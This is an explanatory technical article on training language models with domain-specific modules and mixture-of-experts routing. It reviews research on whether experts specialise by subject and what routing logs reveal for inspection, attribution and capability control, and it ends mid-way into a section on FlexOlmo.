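# Selecting Language Model Components by Domain: Effects on Inspection, Attribution and Control

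## What does it mean to select a model's components by domain?

A language model is a neural network that processes text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It stores what it has learned in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In most models, nobody can identify which parameters store knowledge of medicine or tax law. Selecting components by domain is an attempt to make this possible. During training, developers tie part of the network to a field or a source of text. When a request arrives, the model runs only the parts for the request's domain and any parts used for all requests.

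Much of the interest in such models comes from their efficiency, since idle parts need no computation and sometimes no memory. Another attraction is that a model made of labelled parts might be easier to oversee, because it could be easier to inspect its parts, trace its outputs to the training data, and restrict its capabilities. Whether a model has these oversight benefits depends on details of its construction that the word "modular" tends to leave out.

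### Inside a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers, which pass each token through a stack of similar blocks. Inside the network a token is a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers, and each block changes it in two steps. Self-attention draws in information from earlier tokens; this is how the vector for "it" can come to reflect the noun that "it" stands for. A feedforward layer then works on each token's vector separately. The block adds the result of each step to what came in, instead of replacing it. With hₜ for the vector of token t as it enters the block, *Route Experts by Sequence, not by Token* (2025) gives the two steps in essentially this form:

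xₜ = Attention(h₁, …, hₜ) + hₜ

hₜ′ = Feedforward(xₜ) + xₜ

In a dense model, every parameter takes part in processing every token. A mixture-of-experts model (MoE) splits the feedforward layer into many smaller networks, called experts, and runs only a few of them on each token. A small component called the router makes the choice. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, set out the usual arithmetic. The router computes a score rᵢ for each expert from the token's vector x, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one:

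pᵢ = exp(rᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ)

The layer keeps the k experts with the largest weights and ignores the others. Its output is

y = Σ pᵢ Eᵢ(x) + Σ Sⱼ(x)

where the first sum runs over the k chosen experts Eᵢ, and the second over any shared experts Sⱼ, which run on every token regardless. Suppose there are four experts with scores 2, 1, 0 and −1. The weights come out at about 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. With k = 2, the layer adds 0.64 times the output of expert 1 to 0.24 times the output of expert 2, and never computes experts 3 and 4 at all.

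The router in a standard MoE is trained on two losses, neither of which has a term for subject matter. The first is the usual next-token prediction loss. The second is a penalty for uneven use of experts, n Σ fᵢPᵢ, where n is the number of routed experts, fᵢ is the share of tokens that go to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average weight the router gives that expert. The penalty grows when a few experts receive most of the tokens.

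### One question, three designs

Take a patient's question: is ibuprofen safe for someone on warfarin, a blood thinner?

A dense model runs all its components on every input, but it could still contain a medical region. In *Decodable But Not Detachable*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) looked for such a region in three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They measured how the activity of each of 939,008 neurons in the feedforward layers was divided among four groups of exam questions, one of them biomedical. A neuron with no preference would show 25% for each group. No neuron exceeded 60% for any group, and 99% stayed below 39%. Yet a simple classifier reading the models' internal activity could identify the subject more than 85% of the time. The activity therefore contains the information that a question is medical, but there is no separate set of medical neurons. Even the neurons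 that most favoured one subject were only partly specialized, since silencing them harmed performance on that subject at most 2.4 times as much as on the others.

Languages were much easier to separate. Silencing the 2% of neurons most tied to Chinese in the largest model cut the probability it gave to the correct next Chinese token by a factor of several thousand, but barely affected English. Dense training can therefore produce separable parts, as it did for languages and code, whose tokens overlap little, but not for academic subjects that all use the same English.

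A standard MoE spreads the processing of a question across many experts. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a recent example. The larger version of the model has 61 blocks, each with one shared expert and 384 routed experts, of which six run on any token. One token therefore passes through 366 routed experts, and a question of a dozen tokens involves 4,392 selections. About 49 billion of the model's 1.6 trillion parameters, or 3%, are active at a time. In the first three blocks, a fixed formula selects experts based on the token's identity, so the tokens of "warfarin" go to the same experts whether they come from a hospital note or an advertisement for rat poison. An observer could log all 4,392 selections but would still need some theory of what each expert does to interpret the log.

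The domain-selected design has a module for medicine. A module is a removable set of parameters tied to one domain or data source; it may be one expert, a group of experts or an added block. Around it are the shared parts, usually attention, embeddings (the table that turns tokens into vectors) and a common feedforward block, which run on every input. Something also has to decide which modules run. This selector may be a label on the request, a learned router, a classifier or the user's permissions. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, write the feedforward step of their version, GRAM, as

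y = Σ mᵢ Eᵢ(x)

where each mᵢ is a switch, 1 for on and 0 for off, and the switch for the shared core is always on. On paper this is a small change from the MoE formula. But the weights pᵢ depend on the token and shift from one token to the next, while the switches mᵢ stay put. For the warfarin question the core and the medical module are on and everything else is off, for every token in every block, and an operator can write the whole setting down in one line.

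### What counts as a domain

Selecting components for medicine requires deciding which texts count as medical. In *DEMIX Layers*, Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021) built an early model with one expert per domain and defined a document's domain as the dataset it came from, though they granted that "fundamentally what a domain is remains a matter of debate". Their medical domain consisted of 3.2 million research papers, and Reddit comments formed another domain. If a patient posted the warfarin question on Reddit, this definition would place it in the Reddit domain even though its subject is medical.

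In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) use "domain" for any partition of a dataset. They partitioned the same web pages twice, into 24 topics and into 24 formats such as tutorials or academic writing. Topic and format were nearly independent, scoring about 0.10 on a scale where 0 means that knowing one label doesn't help predict the other and 1 means that they carry the same information. A model split by topic would therefore have different modules from a model split by format, which would have no health module to switch off. Using an algorithm to group the pages doesn't remove the choice between partitions, since the clusters it produced matched topic fairly well (0.46) and format hardly at all (0.13).

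A domain is thus a division that someone designs for a purpose, so what it means for a module to "contain medicine" depends on which documents were labeled as medicine.

### What "modular" runs together

Researchers use "modular" for three choices that a developer can make separately: how training divides the parameters, what decides the selection at run time, and which parts stay shared. After the main training run, DeepSeek trains separate specialist models for mathematics, coding and other fields, then trains a single model to reproduce what the specialists do. Domains shape that training but don't determine what runs afterwards. EMO's training uses document boundaries but no domain labels, yet an operator can keep just the experts that suit one field. FlexOlmo merges experts from separate training runs on predefined domains. *Beyond Monoliths* (Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues, 2025) proposes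 "expert orchestration", which selects among whole models. A router sends each query to one or more of thousands of existing models, guided by other models, called judges, that rate what each one is good at.

| System | What divides the parameters in training | What selects at run time | What every input runs through |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-V4* | The router's own learning, plus pressure towards even load | The router, token by token; a fixed formula in three blocks | Attention, embeddings, one shared expert per block |
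| DEMix, by Gururangan and colleagues | The dataset a document came from | A known label, or an estimated mix of domains | Attention, embeddings |
| EMO, by Wang and colleagues | Document boundaries: each document uses one pool of experts | The router, if need be within a subset fixed for the task | Attention, embeddings, one shared expert per block |
| GRAM, by Roland and colleagues | Domain labels | Whoever sets the switches | Attention, embeddings, a large core feedforward layer |
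| Expert orchestration, by Quirke and colleagues | Separate developers building separate models | A router informed by judges | No common parameters |

The last column deserves more attention than it gets, because shared parts can also learn from medical documents, and removing the medical module leaves what they learned in the model.

### Inspection, attribution and control

"Easier to oversee" is too vague to test, so it helps to split it into three aims.

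Inspection means learning what the model is doing from its active parts. For the warfarin question, a record that the medical module ran adds nothing that a reader couldn't see from the question. The record is useful when it does not match the text. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that answers a mathematics question while strongly activating experts associated with creative writing, which might justify a closer look. A fair test would give two auditors the prompt and the answer, give only one of them the record of modules, and compare how well they predict errors or other behaviour. The test should also include ablation, which means switching a module off and observing what changes, because in the dense models that Armstrong and colleagues examined, subject was easy to read from the activity of neurons whose removal had little effect specific to that subject.

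Attribution means tracing an output to the data behind it. The most direct test is to retrain the model without the suspected documents and see whether the answer changes, but this takes a lot of compute. Identifying the module that produced the output takes less, and narrows the search to the documents that trained that module. How much it narrows the search depends on the size of the domain. In DEMix, tracing an output to the medical expert would still leave 3.2 million papers, and the model's shared parts also learned from the other seven domains.

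Control means ensuring that a capability is absent or out of reach. Roland and colleagues use "capability" loosely to mean the ability to do some kind of task, and they call a set of capabilities a capability profile. In a model with domain modules, the profile is the set of domains switched on for a given user or deployment. The usual standard for absence is data filtering, which means training a model without the domain's documents. A model with the domain's module removed should do about as badly as the filtered model on that domain and about as well on everything else. It also should not regain the capability after a little further training. "Out of reach" is a weaker condition. A medical module, for example, may remain intact on a company's server while the selector does not switch it on for some users. The protection then depends on the selector and the security around it.

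Achieving one aim does not guarantee achieving the others. An operator can delete a module that nobody understands, and a regulator could not use even a perfect log of which modules ran to determine whether a deleted capability could come back.

### The case for modular models

Proponents start from accountability. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) argues that accountability is hard to sustain when models are opaque and a single organisation develops them, because opacity erodes public trust. Microsoft's *Toward modular models* suggests that if someone finds that an expert learned from personal information, copyrighted text or biased data, modular AI may let the developer remove or retrain that expert without changing the rest of the system. The researchers say this needs substantial further work to validate. They also note that the benefits they list assume contributors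 can keep their data private, but some of the 29 methods they surveyed for combining separately trained experts require sharing it.

Quirke and colleagues, most of whom work at Martian, a company that develops model routing, also argue that specialist models are easier to test. A specialist handles a narrower range of inputs, so there is less to check, correct answers are easier to establish, and a repair in one field cannot break another. A user with a legal question could see that the system had sent it to a law model updated with recent cases, instead of guessing whether a generalist's legal reasoning is reliable.

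These points are sensible for separate models, but they apply only partly to modules inside one network, because those modules share attention layers and a repair to a shared part affects all of them. Expert orchestration also focuses on what models do well rather than how they work internally, so the transparency it offers is limited to which model answered and how the judges rated it.

There is also an engineering case for dividing a model by domain. In ordinary post-training, the stage that turns a raw predictor into a usable assistant, all domains go through the same sequence of steps, and later steps can undo earlier ones. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026) reports that safety behaviour degrades when it is followed by reinforcement learning (training by reward) on mathematics and code, and that giving each domain its own pipeline avoids this. Adding or upgrading a domain then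 means training one expert instead of retraining on every domain. The paper's model reaches nearly full performance with four of its five experts active, which is still well short of running only the expert relevant to a question.

Other results support the claim that domains interfere with each other. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) found that models trained with reinforcement learning on several domains at once consistently performed worse than the best single-domain experts. *A Theoretical Framework for Modular Learning of Robust Generative Models* (2026) proves that a combination of separately trained models can outperform one model retrained on all the data, by a margin that depends on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much the domains' text differs.

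### The case against

The main objection is that training in one domain can improve performance in another. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 4-billion-parameter model on 5,000 problems from a single field, then tested it on others. Training on mathematics raised the model's mathematics score by 25.7 percentage points, while training on logic problems raised it by 24.2, science by 20.8 and puzzles by 18.2. A developer who separated mathematics from the other three fields would have lost a good deal of useful training.

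Training on one domain did not help all the others equally, though. On logic problems, the model reached 97.7% after training on logic and no more than 33% after training on any other domain. The order of training also mattered. A model trained on science and then mathematics fell from 38.3% to 25.4% on science. Training on all three domains together gave better results than single-domain training on science and logic tests, and slightly worse results on mathematics tests. Yang and colleagues suspect that mathematics improved so readily because the model's original training had already included plenty of it, and rewarding the model on any problem brought out that knowledge. If so, the experiment shows more about how a model uses existing knowledge than about how it acquires knowledge, which is when most domain modules form.

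The evidence from medicine is mixed. *LiveMedBench* (2026) scored 38 models on clinical cases drawn from online discussions. The general-purpose GPT-5.2 led with 39.2%, and the best medical model, Baichuan M3, reached 25.6%. These models differ in size and developer, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of specialising. *Medmarks* (2026) comes closer by comparing medical models with the general models they were built from, and the medical versions score higher on most of the datasets. A newer general model scored slightly higher than one of the medical models on one part of the benchmark (0.559 to 0.552) but lower on the open-ended part (0.413 to 0.476). Medical training helps a given model, but a better general model can cancel the advantage. Neither benchmark tests modules inside a single network.

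The other objection is that domains have no clear boundaries. Wang and colleagues reject fixed domain labels for training because they consider them ambiguous, hard to obtain and subject to human biases. Wettig and colleagues had to merge comment sections with discussion forums because the language models doing the labelling could not reliably tell them apart, and they filed mathematics under science and technology. Better guidelines might ease these labelling problems, but overlap in what the parameters do is a harder problem. When Armstrong and colleagues silenced the neurons most tied to code, accuracy on school mathematics problems written in plain English fell by 16 to 24 percentage points across the three models, after allowing for the effect of silencing neurons at random. Those were dense models, and training that separates code from the start might place the arithmetic elsewhere.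 Without such training, a developer who removes coding ability to keep a model from writing malware should expect to lose some mathematical ability as well.

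## Do ordinary mixture-of-experts models already have domain experts?

Most evidence suggests that the "experts" in a standard MoE are not sub-networks that each handle one subject, such as medicine or code. Some experts run more often on certain kinds of text, but they also run on a great deal of unrelated text, and an apparent subject is sometimes only a set of words or a style of formatting. If experts did specialise by subject, developers would have domain modules without building them separately, and an auditor could tell what knowledge a model was using by watching its router.

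### Early searches for subject experts

In *Mixtral of Experts*, Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024) tested whether the experts in Mistral AI's Mixtral model specialize by subject. Each of the model's 32 layers has eight experts, two of which run on any token. The researchers gave the model text from the Pile, a large collection sorted by source, and counted how often each expert ran in the first, middle and last layers. Each expert's share of the tokens was nearly the same for biology abstracts, philosophy papers and arXiv preprints, whereas a biology expert would have run more often on the biology abstracts. Only a set of synthetic mathematics problems gave a slightly different result.

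The patterns they did find concerned the form of the text. Indentation in code always went to the same experts, and neighbouring tokens tended to share experts. In the middle layer, consecutive tokens had the same first-choice expert 24% to 28% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance.

A few months later, Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024), in *OLMoE*, got a different result from a model with 64 smaller experts per layer, eight of them active on each token. They defined an expert's specialization in a domain as

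(tokens from the domain that the router sends to the expert) / (all tokens from the domain)

If tokens were routed evenly across experts, each expert would score 8/64, or 12.5%. One expert in the first layer scored nearly 100% on arXiv papers, and many others were well above or below 12.5% for particular sources. Scores were much more even on general web text. Mixtral's scores on the same measure were again close to uniform.

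They also listed the words that most reliably went to particular experts in OLMoE's seventh layer. One expert was the first choice for religious words, another for place names, and another for family members. The closest to a medical expert was the first choice for every occurrence of "icillin" (as in "penicillin"), 92% of "pills" and 85% of "mg". But it was also the first choice for 82% of "login" and 81% of both "password" and "Essay", so it looks more like a spam expert than a medical one.

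Researchers have proposed two explanations for why Mixtral shows so little specialization. Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that its developers started all the experts from a single dense model, which would leave the experts with similar knowledge. *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) compares routing on harmful and harmless prompts, finds the differences more spread out in Mixtral than in two other models, and suggests that when a model has only a few large experts, they have to be generalists. OLMoE differs from Mixtral in both respects, so comparing the two models cannot show which explanation is right.

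Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *OpenMoE*, found no clear specialization by domain or programming language, but clearer specialization for natural languages and mathematics. The strongest pattern was that a given token went to the same few experts regardless of context.

### Two hypotheses about what an expert handles

In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) use "micro-domains" to mean fine-grained kinds of content, such as anatomy or surgical procedures. They argue that text contains far more micro-domains than any layer has experts, so several must share an expert. The question is then which micro-domains share one.

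Under the domain specialisation hypothesis, similar micro-domains share an expert. For example, anatomy, diseases and surgical procedures all go to one expert, which is then a medicine expert. Under the superposed specialisation hypothesis, dissimilar micro-domains share an expert, so anatomy might be grouped with electronics and brand names while the rest of medicine goes to other experts. The name comes from superposition, in which a neural network represents more features than it has neurons by using the same neurons for unrelated features.

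One of the two reasons Lasy and colleagues give for expecting superposed specialisation is interference. A passage about surgery often mentions anatomy, so an expert responsible for both would often have to handle them at once, and the two computations could disturb each other. The same passage rarely mentions resistors, so an expert responsible for surgery and resistors would usually handle only one at a time. This argument leaves out the possibility that related topics need the same computation and could usefully share parameters, which would favour putting them in the same expert. Lasy and colleagues leave open whether experts group tokens by meaning or by the processing the tokens need.

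The other reason is load balancing. During training, the penalty for uneven use pushes the router to spread each batch of text across all the experts. If a batch is small and mostly medical, sending all the medical tokens to one expert would incur the penalty, so the router spreads them out. The effect depends on how much text the penalty covers at a time. OLMoE's batches held four million tokens, enough for thousands of ordinary documents, so a batch dominated by one subject was unlikely. OpenAI has not reported the batch size for gpt-oss-20b, the other model in the study.

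### Testing the hypotheses

Lasy and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find out what each expert responds to. These are small networks that learn to express a model's internal vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature ideally stands for one recognisable thing, such as words for bruising. The dictionaries had 32,768 features for OLMoE and 131,072 for gpt-oss-20b.

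For each expert, they estimated how much removing each feature would lower the expert's routing score relative to the score it needed to be selected. They kept the 20 features that mattered most, with no feature assigned to more than one expert. A language model then described each feature in words, and a clustering algorithm sorted the descriptions into about 50 groups by meaning. If an expert handled one coherent domain, its 20 features should all fall into one group. If the features were random, the expected number of groups would be

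50 × (1 − (49/50)²⁰) ≈ 16.6

In the deepest layer tested in each model, the average was 11.3 groups for gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 for OLMoE, so these experts are about a third of the way from random collections to single-topic specialists.

I would not read the gap between 11 and 1 too literally, though a reader can judge the reasons.

A prediction of exactly one group is strict, because a broad field such as medicine could cover several of the 50. The chance figure also assumes groups of equal size. Unequal groups would lower it, which would weaken the evidence of coherence. The result rules out one subject per expert, but it doesn't measure precisely how mixed the experts are.

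One randomly chosen expert from gpt-oss-20b responds to words for physical injury ("bruised", "blister"), code and mathematical notation, the last parts of brand names, and mentions of electronic components such as diodes. An auditor who saw only its response to injury words might well label it medical.

Lasy and colleagues also repeated the Mixtral experiment on gpt-oss-20b, using about 10 million tokens from 16 parts of the Pile. For each expert and each source, they divided the source's share of the expert's tokens by the source's share of all tokens. A few experts had ratios well above 1 for code or arXiv papers, but most ratios were close to 1.

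The method that gives the paper its name turns the features into a written explanation of when an expert runs. One language model writes the explanation from 45 features per expert, and another uses it to judge whether the expert ran on the highlighted tokens in each of 100 unseen passages. The score is F1, which combines the share of "yes" answers that are correct with the share of real cases found. A perfect score is 1, and answering "yes" every time would score 0.26. On gpt-oss-20b, the explanations scored 0.49, compared with 0.30 for a list of the tokens that most often accompany the expert. On OLMoE, the scores were 0.60 and 0.34.

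Describing several unrelated roles therefore works much better than listing tokens, but the explanations are still rough. In one version of the gpt-oss-20b test, the expert had run on only 47% of the passages that the judge flagged. The study covers only two models, with 32 and 64 experts per layer and no shared experts. A model with far more experts, such as DeepSeek-V4, might have experts with narrower roles.

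### Routing follows the model's internal geometry

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, explain routing without mentioning subjects at all. A router multiplies a token's vector h (its hidden state) by a fixed matrix P to get one score per expert. For any two tokens i and j,

‖Phᵢ − Phⱼ‖ ≤ ‖P‖ · ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖

so the scores can differ only as much as the hidden states do, up to a constant. Tokens with similar hidden states get similar experts. They prove a tighter version of this bound and confirm the pattern in five models. The reverse does not hold, since tokens with very different hidden states sometimes get the same experts. Any specialization by domain therefore comes from how the model arranges its hidden states, and nobody fully understands that arrangement even in dense models.

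A second result from Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick supports the load-balancing argument. Suppose every hidden state in a batch is the sum of a part μ that all the tokens share and a part that differs between tokens. If the router used μ to choose experts, it would push all the tokens toward the same ones, so the load-balancing penalty trains it to ignore μ. In a batch of medical text, μ would include whatever marks the text as medical. They suggest this may explain a 2025 finding by Qiu and colleagues that models lost their specialization by topic when developers applied the penalty to small slices of a batch.

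The same geometry explains part of the OpenMoE result. In gpt-oss-20b, the token "apple" goes to many of the same experts in the first layer whether the surrounding text is about daily life or programming. The overlap shrinks in later layers, where hidden states contain more information about the context. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick think OpenMoE's routing ignored context because the model had too little training.

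They then tried to interpret routing, with little success. They took solutions to 30 competition mathematics problems, written by 60 different models, and compared which experts three MoEs used on them. Two models' solutions to the same problem shared about 60% of their most-used experts, no more than one model's solutions to different problems did, so routing depended about as much on who wrote a solution as on which problem it solved. This shows that routing doesn't identify the problem, but because all the texts were mathematics, the experiment didn't test whether routing identifies the field. They grant that mathematical texts and general web pages tend to have different hidden states and so use different experts.

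Tian, Xu and Li (2026), in *Beyond Geometric Complementarity*, tested whether different experts receive token vectors from separate regions of the vector space. For each expert, they found the 128 directions that best describe the token vectors it receives. They then divided the average distance between two experts' sets of directions by the average variation within a single expert's region. A ratio well above 1 would mean the regions are separate. Across 18 layers in six models, the ratio ranged from 0.776 to 1.060, with a median of 0.969, so two experts' regions differ about as much as different parts of one expert's region do.

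The router's choices still matter. When Tian and colleagues replaced a token's experts with others used equally often, the part of the token's vector not captured by the experts' directions grew by a median factor of 1.28. In 39 further comparisons across three models, the chosen expert always captured more of what the other experts had missed than the best rejected expert did. But its advantage was always smaller with the experts chosen alongside it than with substitutes, because the experts chosen alongside it had already captured much of the same information.

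In a pattern called coherent overlap, the router picks several suitable experts from the same neighbourhood. These experts are not redundant, since adding a lower-ranked one improved next-token prediction in 24 of 39 cases, and the other 15 were inconclusive. An expert's territory describes its inputs, and two experts with similar inputs can compute different things. Overlap is therefore evidence that experts don't strictly divide the input between them, but they could still specialize in other ways.

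### Evidence for domain preferences

Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Gets Activated*, argue that domain experts exist, but they define them more loosely. A domain expert is one that the router favours for a domain, even if it also runs elsewhere. They score each expert by

(1 − H) × A

where A is how often the expert runs on the domain's text and H is the entropy, or uncertainty, of the router's choice. They separately define driver experts as those with a large effect on the output, which they find by disturbing the router's scores and measuring how far the model's predictions shift. The study covers Mixtral, DeepSeek-MoE and Qwen-MoE on three "domains": emotion in television dialogue, school mathematics, and MMLU, an exam benchmark with 57 subjects.

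Most experts were generalists, and only a minority showed a strong preference for a domain. Hu and colleagues then multiplied the router's scores for selected experts by a factor such as 1.2 or 0.8. Raising the scores of domain experts improved DeepSeek-MoE's mathematics accuracy from 84.6% to 86.8%, and lowering them reduced it to 81.3%. They report average gains across the models of 2.08% from raising the scores of domain experts and 3.00% from raising those of driver experts.

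These interventions are stronger evidence than counts of how often experts run, but the results compare the changes with the original model and a retrained router, not with equal changes to randomly chosen experts. In mathematics, raising the domain experts and raising the driver experts gave identical accuracy in all three models, which is odd because lowering them gave different results. Because MMLU counts as one domain, its domain experts respond to "hypertension", "revolution" and "treaty" alike, so they favour exam questions rather than a particular subject such as medicine.

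Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, split MMLU into nine fields, one of which combined biology and medicine. In three models, they found a "standing committee", a small group of experts that received most of the routing weight in every field. They measured the overlap between two fields as the number of top experts the fields shared divided by the number that appeared in either. The overlap averaged about 0.87 in each model, where 1 means identical sets. Experts outside the committee handled more of the field-specific knowledge.

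That overlap is probably higher than it would be in ordinary text, because Wang, Xu and colleagues by default recorded routing only at the last token of each question. At that point in a multiple-choice exam, the model is usually about to produce an answer letter, whatever the subject. Muennighoff and colleagues had found that routing in OLMoE's later layers depends more on the token the model is about to predict than on the token it has just read.

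In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) examined the neurons inside the experts of six models. They scored each neuron by how much it added to a layer's output on chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese text and code, and selected the top 6.25% for each. Two samples from the same domain shared 58% to 74% of these neurons, compared with 15% to 24% for samples from different domains. So the computation differs by domain, but the neurons involved are spread across experts that also serve other domains.

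Domain-specific neurons are concentrated in a minority of experts. For each domain, Zhou and colleagues identified experts with an unusually large share of the neurons selected for that domain alone. These experts made up 13% to 23% of the total but held 66% to 83% of such neurons. The router also tended to favour them for the matching domain, with a median correlation of 0.37 to 0.67 depending on the model. Part of this correlation comes from the method, since a neuron's score includes its expert's routing weight. After adjusting for how often each expert ran, the correlations fell to between 0.16 and 0.38.

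### Why the studies seem to disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from using "specialized" to mean two things. Suppose 2% of a model's text is medical, and an expert runs on 12.5% of all tokens but on half of the medical ones. The router selects it four times as often for medical tokens as for tokens overall, so it is a domain expert in Hu and colleagues' sense. Yet medical tokens make up only 8% of what it processes (0.02 × 0.5 / 0.125). For Lasy and colleagues, an expert whose tokens are 92% non-medical is clearly not a specialist in medicine. They make the same point about reports of experts tied to Spanish, code or safety refusals, which show that an expert takes part in a task but not that it does nothing else.

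Sometimes the groups use the same measurement but emphasise different parts of the result. By Bayes' theorem, the ratio that Lasy and colleagues computed for the Pile equals OLMoE's specialization score divided by the share of all tokens on which the expert runs. OLMoE's arXiv expert would have a ratio of about 8 if it ran on an average share of tokens. Muennighoff and colleagues focused on such exceptions, and Lasy and colleagues on the majority of experts, whose ratios were near 1.

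Studies disagree about whether Mixtral has domain experts. Hu and colleagues conclude that it specializes more strongly than the other two models they tested, but its developers found almost no specialization by domain, as did Muennighoff and colleagues. The earlier finding of almost no specialization is more convincing, because Hu and colleagues define a high score as the mark of a domain expert but then cite Mixtral's low-scoring experts as evidence of specialization. Their three test sets also differ in format as well as subject, and format matters. Zhou and colleagues found that multiple-choice and free-form text on the same kind of content shared only about 35% of their top neurons.

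### What an auditor can learn from a routing log

An auditor could probably use a routing log covering many documents to distinguish mathematics or code from general web text. The log may also reveal much more. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick cite security research on how expert selections can leak a user's query, so a company that keeps such logs should protect them as carefully as the conversations themselves. If the log includes the router's probabilities, it might also help to flag unusual inputs, because in their tests routers were less confident on text with shuffled or reversed tokens.

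The log is much less useful for a single answer. An auditor who sees that the expert for bruises and diodes ran can't tell from this whether the model was processing an injury or a circuit. RouterInterp's explanations help only partly, because their scores measure how well someone can predict routing from a text, while the auditor needs to infer from the routing what the model was processing.

An auditor also cannot rule out that a model used medical knowledge just because the experts most associated with medicine were inactive. In the models that Zhou and colleagues examined, between 17% and 34% of the neurons selected for only one domain were outside the experts most associated with that domain, and most of each domain's top neurons were also important to at least one other domain. The log also does not record what the attention layers contribute.

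An auditor needs a record of which experts the model used throughout its response, because a record for the prompt alone can mislead. In the later layers of gpt-oss-20b, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found that a difficult exam question and an encyclopedia passage about Wimbledon used nearly identical experts while the model was reading. The experts differed only as the model wrote its answer. This effect seems to depend partly on the fixed formatting of gpt-oss conversations, and a model without a reasoning stage did not show it. In another model, however, pairs of prompts with almost the same routing sometimes diverged sharply during the answer, and the prompts' routing did not predict which pairs would.

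Even a complete record of which experts ran doesn't show how they affected the output. To measure their effect, researchers have to change the routing and observe the output, as Hu and colleagues did. But a standard MoE has no obvious set of experts to change for medicine, and Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick see no reason to expect routing to match human categories unless developers explicitly train for it.

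## How are components made to specialise by domain?

Developers who want a medical module have to train for one, and the main methods all rely on the fact that training adjusts only the parameters that ran. An expert that never runs on medical text learns nothing from it, so the choice of which experts run on which documents determines what each expert can learn. The shared parts run on all the text, so they learn from all of it unless developers freeze them.

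The methods differ in how much a developer has to know about the text. DEMix requires a domain label for every document. FlexOlmo requires only a separate dataset from each owner. For EMO, the developer has to know where each document begins and ends, but not what it is about.

### DEMix: one expert for each label

Gururangan and colleagues replaced every feedforward layer in a transformer with eight experts, one for each dataset in their training text. Instead of a learned router, a fixed rule sets the weight of expert j:

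gⱼ = 1 if j matches the document's label, otherwise 0

All the tokens in a medical paper go to the medical expert in every layer. Training on the paper updates that expert and the shared attention layers and embeddings, but not the other seven experts. The developers give every domain the same amount of training, so the recipe needs no load-balancing penalty.

Hard assignment also reduces communication between processors. In ordinary dense training, every processor holds a copy of the whole model and exchanges updates with all the others. In DEMix, each processor works on one domain and exchanges expert updates only with others on that domain. At the largest model size, each processor performed 55 trillion operations per second, compared with 51 trillion in dense training.

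Gururangan and colleagues trained DEMix and a dense model for about 48 hours each and compared their perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text (lower is better). Each test text went to the expert for its own dataset. These are the results at the largest size, where both models use 1.3 billion parameters per token:

| Test domain | Dense | DEMix |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science papers | 13.5 | 12.2 |
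| Product reviews | 14.0 | 12.6 |
| Medical papers | 9.5 | 9.2 |
| Newswire sentences | 11.8 | 11.5 |
| Court opinions | 6.8 | 6.7 |
| Web pages | 13.8 | 14.6 |
| News articles | 12.5 | 13.3 |
| Reddit comments | 28.4 | 30.6 |
| Average | 13.8 | 13.8 |

DEMix had a clear lead at the smallest size (18.4 against 20.6 with 125 million parameters), but it shrank as the models grew.

The losses occur in the most varied domains. A DEMix expert learns from one dataset, while a dense feedforward layer learns from all eight. This isolation does little harm on computer science papers, but web pages and news resemble much of the other text, so their experts could have benefited from training on it. Consistent with this, the experts trained on web pages and news predicted other domains fairly well, while the medical expert mostly did not. Results on Reddit may also have worsened because it supplied about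 a third of the corpus, and giving every domain equal training reduced its share. The same balancing made a dense model worse on Reddit as well.

That balancing slightly favours DEMix in the tie at 13.8. A dense model trained on equally balanced data reached 13.6, and one that was also given a domain label at the start of each text reached 13.4. So at this size, giving a dense model domain labels worked better than giving each domain its own expert. The argument for DEMix depends on what developers can do with its separate modules after training.

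One such use is adding a domain. To add COVID-19 research, the developers copied the medical expert, trained only the copy on the new papers and left everything else frozen. The model could not forget its earlier domains, because none of the old parameters changed. Adding eight experts in this way cut average perplexity on their domains from 17.0 to 12.5 at the largest size, and left it at 13.4 on the original eight. (Both tests blended several experts' outputs, which also improves on the 13.8 in the table.)

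Hard assignment did much worse in a recent test. In *SpecDrop*, Wang and Lei (2026) trained small language models, each with about 30 million parameters in total, on seven domains. DEMix had a perplexity of 53.3, against 44.8 for a dense model. The gap is this large partly because the models were matched in total size, which leaves each DEMix expert with about a seventh of the feedforward parameters. Gururangan and colleagues had instead matched the parameters used per token. Hard assignment therefore seems to waste memory more than computation.

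Wang and Lei's own method softens the rule. Every branch runs on every text, but the branch for the text's domain gets more weight:

y = Σ pₖhₖ / S + h_shared

Here hₖ is the output of branch k, pₖ is larger for the matching branch than for the others, S is the sum of the pₖ, and h_shared comes from a block that always runs at full weight. This version had a perplexity of 45.4, compared with 45.3 for the same architecture without labels, so the labels did not improve prediction. They did make the branches specialise: in 94% of cases, removing the branch assigned to a domain harmed performance on that domain more than removing any other branch did, compared with 14% by chance.

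Wang and Lei attribute the lack of gain to blurry domains, since 56% of the 512-token passages in their test data spanned two or more content clusters. They may be right, but purer passages did not benefit more than mixed ones. They suggest that the blurring acts through the training data as a whole rather than passage by passage.

Their image experiments support shared parts more strongly. A classifier with hard assignment labelled 57.7% of test images correctly without a shared block and 77.0% with one that was always on. Gururangan and colleagues had found that shared layers hurt performance, but they alternated shared layers with expert layers, so some layers had no specialists. Putting a shared block beside the experts keeps specialists in those layers.

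### FlexOlmo: one expert for each data owner

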